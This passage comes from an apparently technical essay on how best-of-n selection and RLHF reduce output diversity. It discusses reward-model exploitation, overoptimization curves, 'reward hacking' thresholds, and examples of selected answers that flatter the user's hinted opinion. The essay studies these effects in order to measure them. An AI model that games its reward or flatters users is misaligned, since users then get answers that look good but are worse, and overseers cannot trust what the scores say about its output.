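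*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that best-of-n is the optimal solution to a particular RLHF problem. Since u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · log u), the best-of-n and RLHF formulas match when the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1). A pool of 16 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.067, and a pool of 1,000 to a β of 0.001. If responses repeat, the reward needs a correction of at most log n/(n − 1), or 0.18 at n = 16. Using raw scores as the reward gives the same family of target distributions only if the scores have a maximum and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution.

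The logarithm also shows that selection has its largest effect at the low percentiles. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises log u by 3.9, but moving from the median to the very top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conclude that this reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages exceptional ones.

For a template such as bullets, the two targets are closer than you would expect from their formulas. In the earlier example, 10 percent of base responses have bullets, bullets add one unit to the score, and the remaining variation in scores is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The RLHF target multiplies the odds of bullets by exp(1/β). For each n, the table uses the β that gives the RLHF target the same KL divergence from the base policy as best-of-n.

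| n | KL (nats) | Bullets, best-of-n | Matching β | Bullets, RLHF target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 34% | 0.57 | 39% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 52% | 0.41 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 71% | 0.32 | 71% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 88% | 0.24 | 87% |

At an equal KL divergence, both methods make the template about equally common. But RLHF can move much further from the base policy. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target in this example lies about 52 nats from the base policy, and more than 99.9 percent of its responses have bullets. Best-of-n would need a pool of about 10^23 responses to move as far. RLHF training may stop well short of its target, but the number of samples in a pool doesn't limit how far it can move.

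### Large and small majorities

The same paper explains how RLHF can turn a majority preference into near unanimity. If a share p of annotators prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two answers a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The RLHF target divides this gap by β and exponentiates it, which raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β. With an 80 percent majority and β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

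Best-of-n can exaggerate a majority even more, but only when little else affects the score. In the table below, the base policy recommends Python and JavaScript equally often, and the formula gives Python's score advantage for each majority. One best-of-16 column covers one-word answers, where all answers naming the same language get the same score. The other covers long answers, whose scores also vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 1.

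| Annotators who prefer Python | RLHF target, β = 0.1 | Best-of-16, one-word answers | Best-of-16, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | over 99.99% | 52% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | 67% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 93% |

With one-word answers, selection removes nearly all disagreement even when annotators are almost evenly split. With long answers, which make up most chat answers, selection removes less disagreement than RLHF does at every majority in the table, because a well-written case for JavaScript can still be selected.

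### When training misses its target

So far the comparison has assumed that training reaches its target. A model can lose variety because the target itself is narrow, as with the 80 percent majority, or because the optimizer ends up somewhere narrower than the target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarize a result about narrow targets by GX-Chen and colleagues. Under common reward settings, the ideal policy is concentrated on few responses whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL divergence, so the penalty alone doesn't preserve the starting model's variety.

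*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes the second kind for tasks where a checker passes or fails each answer. As β shrinks, the ideal target approaches the base policy restricted to passing answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and a small β then favors whichever policy the model can represent that passes most often, even if that policy nearly always gives the same answer.

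Dymetman's toy example has five possible answers, three of which pass. One policy passes 93 percent of the time and gives the passing answers in roughly the same proportions as the base policy. Another passes 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. With the paper's probabilities, the second policy scores higher on the training objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Best-of-n avoids this trade-off if it picks at random among passing answers. Half of the base policy's responses pass, so best-of-10 returns a passing answer 99.9 percent of the time and keeps the passing answers in the same proportions as the base policy.

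The path of training can also break a tie between equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner that adjusts one number for each possible answer. If answer i has probability p_i and scores a_i above the current average, then

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

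Suppose a model gives answer A 40 percent of the time and answers B and C 30 percent each, and A and B score 1 while C scores 0. A and B both score 0.3 above the average. The formula gives 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, so A becomes more likely relative to B only because the model samples it more often, although the two are equally good. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking would keep the ratio of A to B at 4 to 3.

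Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but it can be very slow, because as C disappears, the average score approaches 1 and the advantage of A and B shrinks toward zero. In this example, the equations show that A reaches 90 percent of the good answers only when C has fallen to about 3 responses in 10,000. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio of A to B back toward its starting value. The mechanism is real, but its existence doesn't establish how much variety a training run of ordinary length will lose.

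RLHF can also change outputs for prompts unlike those in its training data, because it adjusts one set of weights that serves every prompt. Rewarding bullets in recipes, for example, may make them more common in condolence letters, even if the training data contained no condolence letters. Best-of-n selects from the base policy's samples for each prompt separately, so it can't put bullets in condolence letters if the base policy never does.

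### The direct comparison of 2023

Kirk and colleagues compared the two methods directly on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example summaries (supervised fine-tuning), then either trained it further with RLHF, at β = 0.05, or ran best-of-16 on it with the same reward model.

RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt diversity, in both word sequences and meaning, but had a much smaller effect on across-prompt diversity. On both measures, the best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across prompts as the fine-tuned model's, or more varied. With GPT-4 as the judge, the best-of-16 summaries beat human-written ones more often than the RLHF summaries did. The smaller loss of variety under selection was therefore not due to a smaller improvement in the summaries.

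A second set of experiments used OPT, an older model family, with pools of 64 samples. The table gives mean embedding distances for two of the five model sizes.

| Model size | Diversity | Fine-tuned model | Best-of-64 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Per prompt | 0.48 | not reported | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | Across prompts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | Per prompt | 0.45 | not reported | 0.06 |
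| 6.7 billion | Across prompts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The larger RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary every time it received the same post, yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. We should expect this from a good summarizer with little randomness, because different posts need different summaries. Best-of-n could have had a similar effect. Kirk and colleagues reported its diversity only across prompts, so their results show that it did not make summaries of different posts much more alike on this task, but not whether it made repeated summaries of one post more alike.

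The sampling temperatures complicate the comparison slightly. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity on outputs sampled at temperature 1, but their standard best-of-16 setup samples its pools at 0.7. If the diversity test used those pools, the selected outputs came from a less varied set than the fine-tuned model's outputs and were still as diverse. The figures would then overstate any loss caused by selection itself.

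Their test of the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained RLHF models with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A higher β should keep the model closer to the starting model, but the models with higher penalties produced less varied and generally worse summaries. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the ideal target at β = 1 is only half a nat from the starting model, closer than best-of-16 is. A large loss of variety at that setting would probably come from the optimizer rather than the target. The formulas are therefore a better guide to selection, which follows its formula exactly, than to RLHF.

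### Losses by training stage

Developers now train chat models in several stages, and RLHF is not always the stage that removes the most variety. Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the weights after each stage. All the versions they studied have about 7 billion parameters and begin from the same pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model and has the same ideal target as RLHF. The last is reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using rewards that a program can check.

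The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in per-prompt embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

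Most of the loss came before training used any preference data or reward. DPO, which learns from preferences, still removed 23 points from Instruct, but it removed only 4 from Think, which had little variety left to lose. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model preserved nearly all the variety, which contradicts a strong reading of Sinha and colleagues, but it also improved the model much less. On the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61 percent of problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

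The training data probably explains much of the difference between Think and Instruct. Think's fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on a broader collection, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. Instruct therefore also trained for longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of broader data from that of additional training. When the researchers made the Think models skip their written reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the answers became no more varied overall, so the reasoning itself was not the cause of Think's lower diversity.

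Skobelev and colleagues found support for the idea that a fine-tuned model becomes about as varied as its training data. They measured how often two answers to the same survey question matched, for models and for human respondents. Three of four chat models started with median match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After enough fine-tuning on real survey answers, all four were close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. Fine-tuning on the narrow output of two models should therefore produce a narrow model.

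Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which users don't miss. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues took tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity over all 16 responses, then over only the correct ones. The drop that remains among correct responses is genuine narrowing.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following formatting instructions) | 83% |
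| Math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Training mostly removed variety among incorrect answers on HumanEval, but among correct answers on IFEval. The HumanEval figure may be too low because it relies on embeddings, which can miss differences in how a program works. A separate comparison of program structure found the Think model's correct solutions fairly uniform. For stories and contested questions, the lost variety can't be divided into correct and incorrect answers. Think and Instruct stories beat the pretrained model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

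The same test would be useful for best-of-n. If the winners at n = 100 are less varied than the base policy's responses, comparing the diversity of only the correct responses in each set would show how much of the loss came from removing incorrect ones.

### Uniformity in pretrained models

Some of the uniformity may predate all of these stages. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that pretraining creates it and that later training reveals and strengthens it. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. After fine-tuning, the responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly. That level is weak evidence by itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between responses that expressed different ideas. But the ranking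 of requests by how uniform their responses were changed little between fine-tuning and the later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that avoided the test topics and their usual images. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model still favored one image for each topic, though it could not have learned these images from the examples.

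The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favored, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of responses. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1 and 12 percent. After a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. Fine-tuning introduced an implausible image only after the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. Their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies preferences but doesn't introduce them therefore applies to rare examples, not to patterns that recur throughout the training data.

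Even without fine-tuning, a change of prompt made the pretrained models' output more uniform. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the Llama model's images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river, and 85 percent of Olmo 3's compared it to a thief. These tests cover one kind of request on five topics, so they don't show that all uniformity begins in pretraining. They are consistent with the large losses that Karouzos and colleagues found, because a pretrained model can produce varied text in one context and uniform text in another.

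Reward models may reinforce these favorites. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to choose the response to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when two responses are equally correct. A reward model trained on such choices would score the river metaphor higher because it is familiar, and both RLHF and best-of-n would then make it more common.

### Selecting from a trained model

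Best-of-n usually runs on a model that has already had some RLHF, so the two kinds of narrowing can add up. Suppose RLHF has raised the share of bulleted responses from 10 to 71 percent, as its target does at β = 0.32. If the developer then runs best-of-16 with the same reward model, 95 percent of the winners have bullets, and the chance that two answers to the same prompt match in layout rises from 59 to 90 percent. Without RLHF, the same selection gives 34 percent bulleted winners. In this example, best-of-16 after RLHF produces more uniform layouts than best-of-60,000 without it.

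A narrow pool also leaves fewer distinct outputs to select from. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7 percent of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2 percent. With 16 attempts and a perfect selector, Think solved 95.7 percent and Instruct solved 98.2 percent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's smaller gain to its repeating the same solutions.

Majority voting, which returns the most common of 16 answers, showed the same pattern. It added 0.4 points to Think's score on GSM8K and 24 points to the pretrained model's. Much of that gap arose because Think was already right 93 percent of the time and had little room to improve. In a fairer comparison, between two models that each solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems, voting added 15 points for the model whose correct answers were more varied and 7 for the other.

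Kirk and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning without RLHF for applications that sample repeatedly and keep the best result. The Olmo 3 results complicate this advice, because fine-tuning on narrow data can remove more variety than the preference stage does. Developers would do better to measure the pool's variety directly than to infer it from the training method.

### Training on the selected responses

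Developers can also train a model on the winners of best-of-n, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would write a best-of-n response on its first attempt. This would save the compute needed to generate and score n responses, but it would also build the narrowing into the model, so users could no longer avoid it by asking for an unselected response.

Repeating the procedure quickly leads to very large effective pools, so pools of tens of thousands, which seemed impractical for a product, become practical during training. Sessa and colleagues point out that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round on the original model with a pool of n^M. Four perfect rounds with 16 responses each therefore match best-of-65,536. In the bullet example, the share of bulleted responses would rise from 10 percent to 34 percent after one round and to about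 88 percent after four.

A model trained to imitate best-of-n imperfectly may produce a wider or narrower range of responses than best-of-n itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses that best-of-n selects heavily penalizes the model for missing any of them, so it tends to cover them all, along with some that best-of-n would reject. The reverse objective penalizes the model for responses that best-of-n seldom returns, so the model tends to concentrate on a few likely winners. Sessa and colleagues combined the two objectives. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, the combination stayed closer to the best-of-n distribution, measured in both directions, than either objective alone.

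Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when this loop runs indefinitely. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers users four images per request. Users pick a favorite, the favorites end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. In the mathematical version, the current model produces K outputs, and a user picks output k with probability exp(r_k) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K, where r is an output's score. The highest-scoring output is the most likely pick, but unlike in best-of-n, it isn't always chosen. The next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly.

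Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, and the variance eventually falls to zero. If the original model reaches the highest reward with some positive probability, the loop converges to that model restricted to its top-scoring outputs. This need not be a single output. If a thousand different images share the highest reward, all of them survive in their original proportions. But reward models seldom give exactly equal scores to different long responses, so in practice the surviving set could be very small.

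When K is large, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds match the RLHF target with β = 1/t. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 80 percent of people prefer the first. After one round, the model gives the first answer 80 percent of the time, in proportion to people's preferences. The share rises to 94 percent after two rounds. After ten rounds it is 99.9999 percent, the same as for RLHF at β = 0.1, and the minority's choice has nearly disappeared.

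Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, a selection step kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output. Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the class proportions still grew steadily more unequal, presumably because some classes are easier to recognize. A reward for clarity in text might similarly favor subjects or opinions that are easy to state clearly.

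Adding original data in every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed bound, no matter how many rounds follow. With K = 4 and 10 percent selected data, the bound is 0.4 nats. With K = 16, the proof applies only if selected data stays below about 6 percent. Staying below 1/K is sufficient to limit the drift but may not be necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the class proportions stayed roughly equal when selected outputs made up a third of the data.

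This protection depends on who does the selecting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the selection was malicious. The theory also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while the models change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the main risks. Readers who see mostly bulleted answers may come to expect them, and a reward model trained on their ratings would then favor bullets even more.

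## Whether uniformity shows exploitation or better answers

Suppose nearly every winner at n = 1,000 has the same layout or gives the same advice. The reward model may have overrated that layout or advice, or the other responses may have been worse. The pools may also have held several equally good kinds of answer, with the reward model picking the same kind every time. All three cases could produce the same winners, so we can't tell the cases apart by measuring the winners' diversity.

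### Three explanations for the same winners

Suppose a template adds b to a response's reward and v to its true quality, measured in the same units. Its spread is a quality gain if b equals v, because the template improves answers as much as it raises the reward. It is exploitation if b is larger than v and responses with the template beat better responses without it, because the reward model's error lowers the quality of the answers users get. It is arbitrary choice if v is zero and b is slightly above zero, because the template beats only responses that are about as good, so variety is lost and quality does not change.

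Arbitrary choice also involves unearned reward, so it is strictly the mildest form of exploitation. It deserves a separate name because nobody who receives the favored answer could have received a better one. The harm is visible only across many answers.

| Prompt | Exploitation | Better answers | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Long, confident, wrong derivations beat short correct ones | Every winner says 9 | Every winner factors 196 as 2² · 7², and none lists the divisors |
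| Write the opening of a story about a missing dog. | Every opening is stuffed with adjectives that readers dislike | No winner forgets the dog | Every story begins at dawn, though readers like a start in mid-conversation just as much |
| Should the voting age be sixteen? | Every winner flatters the opinion the user hinted at | Every winner states the current law correctly | Every winner says yes, though the pools held equally good arguments for no |

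The divisor question comes from Jain and colleagues, who argue that whether a difference between answers matters depends on the task. On a math problem, users want one answer but may benefit from different ways of reaching it. By that standard, nothing is lost when every selected response gives the answer 9, but a student who didn't follow the factoring method and asks again is worse off if every response uses it.

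A single set of winners can also show all three. Every answer to the divisor question might be correct, use factoring and have pointless bold headings, so each attribute needs its own explanation.

### The argument for exploitation

The case that uniform winners reveal an exploited reward model rests on three premises:

1. The winners share a template.
2. The template earns more reward than its effect on quality justifies.
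3. That excess decides which responses win.

There is little evidence that winners from large pools share a template. In the experiments described earlier, the shares of winners with bold text and lists rose by less than ten percentage points. The other two explanations also predict a shared template, so even a very strong pattern would not favor exploitation over them.

The claim of excess reward has better support, though only for some templates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* edited answers to amplify one feature at a time, such as jargon or list structure. For each feature, three people compared two versions of 100 answers, and the majority decided which was better. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with that majority 39.4 percent of the time overall. The four reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15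 percent for lists. Preference models chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time, but people usually preferred it too.

These percentages give the direction of a preference but not its size, and the size determines how much of the reward is unearned. The Bradley–Terry formula offers a way to estimate it. If an edit raises the score by Δr, and a share h of annotators prefer the edited version, then

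excess = Δr − log(h / (1 − h)).

Suppose that turning prose into a list adds 1.0 to the score and that 60 percent of people prefer the list. Their preference justifies a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the other 0.59 is excess. This calculation works only if score gaps generally match vote shares. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores against held-out labels to make them match.

One objection is that annotators are a poor standard. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that people favor longer answers and answers that agree with them. A reward model that copied those judgments perfectly would show no excess under the formula, yet selection could still fill answers with padding. This padding is an improvement, not exploitation, if true quality means what annotators would choose. But if it means how useful the answer is to someone who has to act on it, the annotators have the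 same fault as the reward model. Experimenters should therefore say which standard applies before looking at the selected answers.

The opposite mistake is to treat all reward for length as unearned. The same paper cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length bias each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Whether extra length is padding or substance depends on the prompt, so an excess measured on average may be wrong for many individual prompts.

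The remaining premise is that the excess score decides which response is selected. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that the gaps between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses clustered near zero, even though GPT-4's grades for a sample of the pairs spanned the whole range from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior". If good and bad responses get nearly the same score, a small unearned bonus could determine which one is selected.

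However, whether a gap in scores is small depends on how much scores vary within the pool. If scores follow a normal curve, the best response in a pool beats the runner-up by an average of 0.48 standard deviations at n = 16, but by only 0.30 at n = 1,000. An excess in score that is too small to change the winner in most small pools can therefore swap the top two responses in a large one.

But the excess is only one of the things that affect the score, which is why bold text spread only modestly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment despite its strong advantage in matched pairs. So the premise is true to a degree. To measure that degree, a researcher can subtract the estimated excess from every response that has the template, select again from the same pools, and count how often the winner changes. If it rarely does, the reward model has a bias, but that bias doesn't explain the uniformity.

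### The argument for better answers

Uniform outputs may mean that selection is finding better answers. This explanation requires that the discarded responses were mostly worse and that good answers to the prompt resemble one another. If both are true, the variety that selection removed was not worth keeping.

Discarded responses are worse on average in most tests. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using tasks whose answers a program can verify. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as responses overall. But explaining uniformity as the result of better answers requires a much stronger claim, that few of the discarded responses are as good as the winner. Discarded responses could be worse on average even if 40 percent of a pool of 1,000 were as good as the winner, and selection would then discard about 400 responses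 that were no worse.

Whether good answers resemble one another depends on the prompt. Correct answers to the divisor question all give 9, while wrong answers can vary. Good openings for a story about a missing dog have little in common beyond their subject. Jain and colleagues suggest that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every task. When they asked for the kind of variety that suits each task, they could increase it in stories and opinions without changing the single answer to a factual question. A loss of variety in story openings therefore can't be justified as necessary for good writing.

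A defender of selection can reply that only useful variety should count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) applies this idea to training by measuring diversity only among outputs that meet a quality standard. Good outputs from models trained on preferences were more similar to one another than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning, but the preference-trained models produced so many more good outputs that their total variety was higher.

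The same could happen with selection. Suppose 16 unselected responses from the base policy include four good ones, each with a different idea, while 16 winners are all good but contain only six different ideas among them. The winners then give a reader more good ideas. The comparison can reverse with more responses. If 160 unselected responses contain 40 good ones with 20 different ideas, and 160 winners still contain the same six, the base policy offers more. This defense of selection is therefore convincing for one user who asks a few times, but much less so for a service that answers the same question thousands of times.

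If the selected responses are less varied than the equally good responses in the pool, removing bad answers can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues used this comparison to separate the removal of errors from a real loss of variety in training, and it would also work for selection.

### Quality as the pool grows

Overoptimization would be direct evidence that selection has started to reward something other than quality. The classic measurements are those of Gao and colleagues, from 2022, who tracked the score of their "gold" model as proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters selected from bigger and bigger pools. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They fitted the curve

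gold gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL.

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance from the base policy, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces that gain. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about n = 150, and lose a third of its peak gain by n = 60,000. The form of the curve, chosen from smaller pools, correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000, so it also holds beyond the data used to choose it.

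Normally distributed random error in the proxy can explain why true quality rises less than the proxy score, but not why it falls. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normal with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is real, so more selection still improves quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they saw must come from noise with a different distribution or from some other kind of error.

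Their models were small by present standards. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score across pool sizes grew in line with √(log M), so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before.

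A simplified model explains why. If true quality has standard deviation σ across responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, then the gain from selection is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the base policy. The bound takes the smaller of two limits, one set by how hard we select and the other by how much the comparisons reveal. At n = 1,000, K is 5.9 nats. The data becomes the tighter limit unless roughly 370 of the responses in the training comparisons would also suit the prompt. Beyond that point, a larger pool can keep concentrating the winners without improving them, which is how arbitrary choice would look from outside.

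Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall of quality as a winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. In best-of-n, the highest score often belongs to a response that the reward model overrates. An invented case shows how the two phases arise. Suppose that responses in the bottom half by score are useless, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, and those in the top 1 percent are useless again because they trick the reward model. The winner is good unless it comes from the top 1 percent or the whole pool comes from the bottom half, so the chance of a good winner is

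0.99^n − 0.5^n.

The chance of selecting a good answer is 49 percent at n = 1, peaks at 93 percent at n = 6, and falls to 85 percent at n = 16 and 37 percent at n = 100. Adding samples at first helps selection avoid the bottom half of answers, but a large pool nearly always contains a trick. Khalaf and colleagues call the pool size at the peak the hacking threshold.

Their main theorem, which they call the "inevitability of reward hacking", allows four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. A decline is therefore not inevitable. Their experiments used 12,600 responses to each prompt and small proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Some of the runs showed improvement followed by decline. Because the reward models were weaker and the labels noisier than a commercial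 developer would accept, these runs show that this pattern can occur but not how often it does.

### Errors at the top of the score range

Two papers from October 2026 trace the outcome to the highest scores. The effect of error tails on bullets, described earlier, follows from a result Gui and colleagues prove about quality. As n grows, quality keeps rising toward its maximum if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, and falls back to that of a random response if they are heavy-tailed. The selected response can be even worse than a random one if the errors are largest for bad responses, because bad responses then get the highest scores.

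In simulations with pools of up to 512, strongly heavy-tailed errors produced a clear decline in quality every time. Declines were rare on real responses. Among the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the responses with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six, all on a set of short programming problems. When Eurus-RM-7B was the reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered the share from the start. With InternLM2-7B, for example, it fell by 17.1 points between n = 1 and n = 32.

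These results are evidence against the claim that best-of-n generally ruins quality, but they cover only 32 responses per prompt. A defect in the top 0.1 percent of responses can change average quality by at most 3 percent of its range at n = 32, but by up to 63 percent at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can certify a reward model for larger pools. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a similar point about rare exploits. An exploit that the base policy produces once in 10,000 responses appears in 0.3 percent of pools of 32 and in 99.8 percent of pools of 60,000.

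For questions with a right answer, a reward model can help in small pools but do harm in very large ones, because the highest-scoring incorrect answer can overtake the highest-scoring correct one, as described earlier for bullets. If correct answers score one unit higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the two highest scores are equal at about n = 260, according to the formula from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

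Even a reward model that eventually selects correct answers as n grows converges slowly. A perfect checker fails only when the pool contains no correct answer, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. With normally distributed scores, an imperfect reward model's failure rate shrinks only about as fast as a power of n. A few wrong winners in large pools on the divisor question therefore don't show that exploitation is increasing, because the failure rate may still be falling slowly.

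### Why quality and diversity need separate measurements

None of these experiments on quality measured how varied the winners were. A falling gold score doesn't imply that the answers are becoming repetitive, or vice versa.

| Quality | Diversity | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Wrong answers to an arithmetic question disappear |
| Stays the same | Falls | A slight preference picks one of several equally good answers |
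| Falls | Falls | One overrated template displaces better responses |
| Falls | Rises | Assorted wrong answers overtake a single right one |
| Returns to average | Returns to the base level | Heavy-tailed errors pick winners almost at random |

The fourth row describes what could happen on the divisor question if high-scoring wrong answers won more often. Suppose that at some pool size 90 percent of winners give the correct answer, 9, and the rest are split evenly among five wrong numbers. The effective number of answers is 1.6. If the share answering 9 then drops to 50 percent, with the rest still split evenly among the five, the effective number rises to 4.5. An experimenter who measured only diversity would report an improvement, even though fewer winners are correct.

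In the last row, the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to what a response says, so the winner of a very large pool is the response with the largest error in its favor. Such winners are as varied as the base policy's own responses, and no better. Selection has overoptimized the reward model without spreading any template. Exploitation produces uniformity only when the errors consistently favor the same attribute.

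### Near ties and disagreement among raters

Arbitrary choice should be most common where many answers are about equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues studied 50 open-ended requests. For each request, they gathered 25 human ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 judgments on each of 10 pairs of responses. They compared the average human ratings with scores from language models, language-model judges and six leading reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less well among responses of similar quality and among those that raters disagreed about. Other ways of choosing these subsets gave consistent results.

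Part of this decline occurs because the responses being compared vary less in quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error of equal variance, which gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. Among responses with a quarter of that variance in quality, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the reward model's errors are no larger. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models are especially inaccurate when responses are close in quality.

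The cause hardly matters for selection, however, because when the real differences between responses are small, whatever else affects the score determines the winner. Jiang and colleagues add that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so a model trained on those scores learns to overvalue one of them. Best-of-n would have the same effect if the score differences always favored the same kind of response.

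How much uniformity a small preference produces depends on how much the rest of the score varies. Suppose that "yes" and "no" answers on the voting age are equally common and equally good, and the reward model gives "yes" an edge of 0.1 standard deviations. At n = 1,000, 58 percent of winners say yes, which few people would call a collapse. If the remaining variation in scores were a tenth as large, the same edge would equal a full standard deviation, and 97 percent would say yes. Arbitrary choice is therefore a plausible explanation for uniformity in short answers and in pools where all the responses score about the same. Near-unanimity among long essays of uneven quality would suggest a larger edge, which is easier to detect and harder to dismiss as a tie-break.

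When raters disagree, two answers with the same average rating may not be equally good for everyone. An answer that half of the raters love and half dislike can have the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable. If selection always returns the acceptable one, average quality stays the same, but the people who would have loved the other answer are worse off. On a disputed political question, they may be a large part of the audience. Reporting the spread of ratings as well as the average would reveal this difference between the answers.

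### How to tell the cases apart

An experimenter can separate the explanations by making several measurements on the same pools. None of them is sufficient alone.

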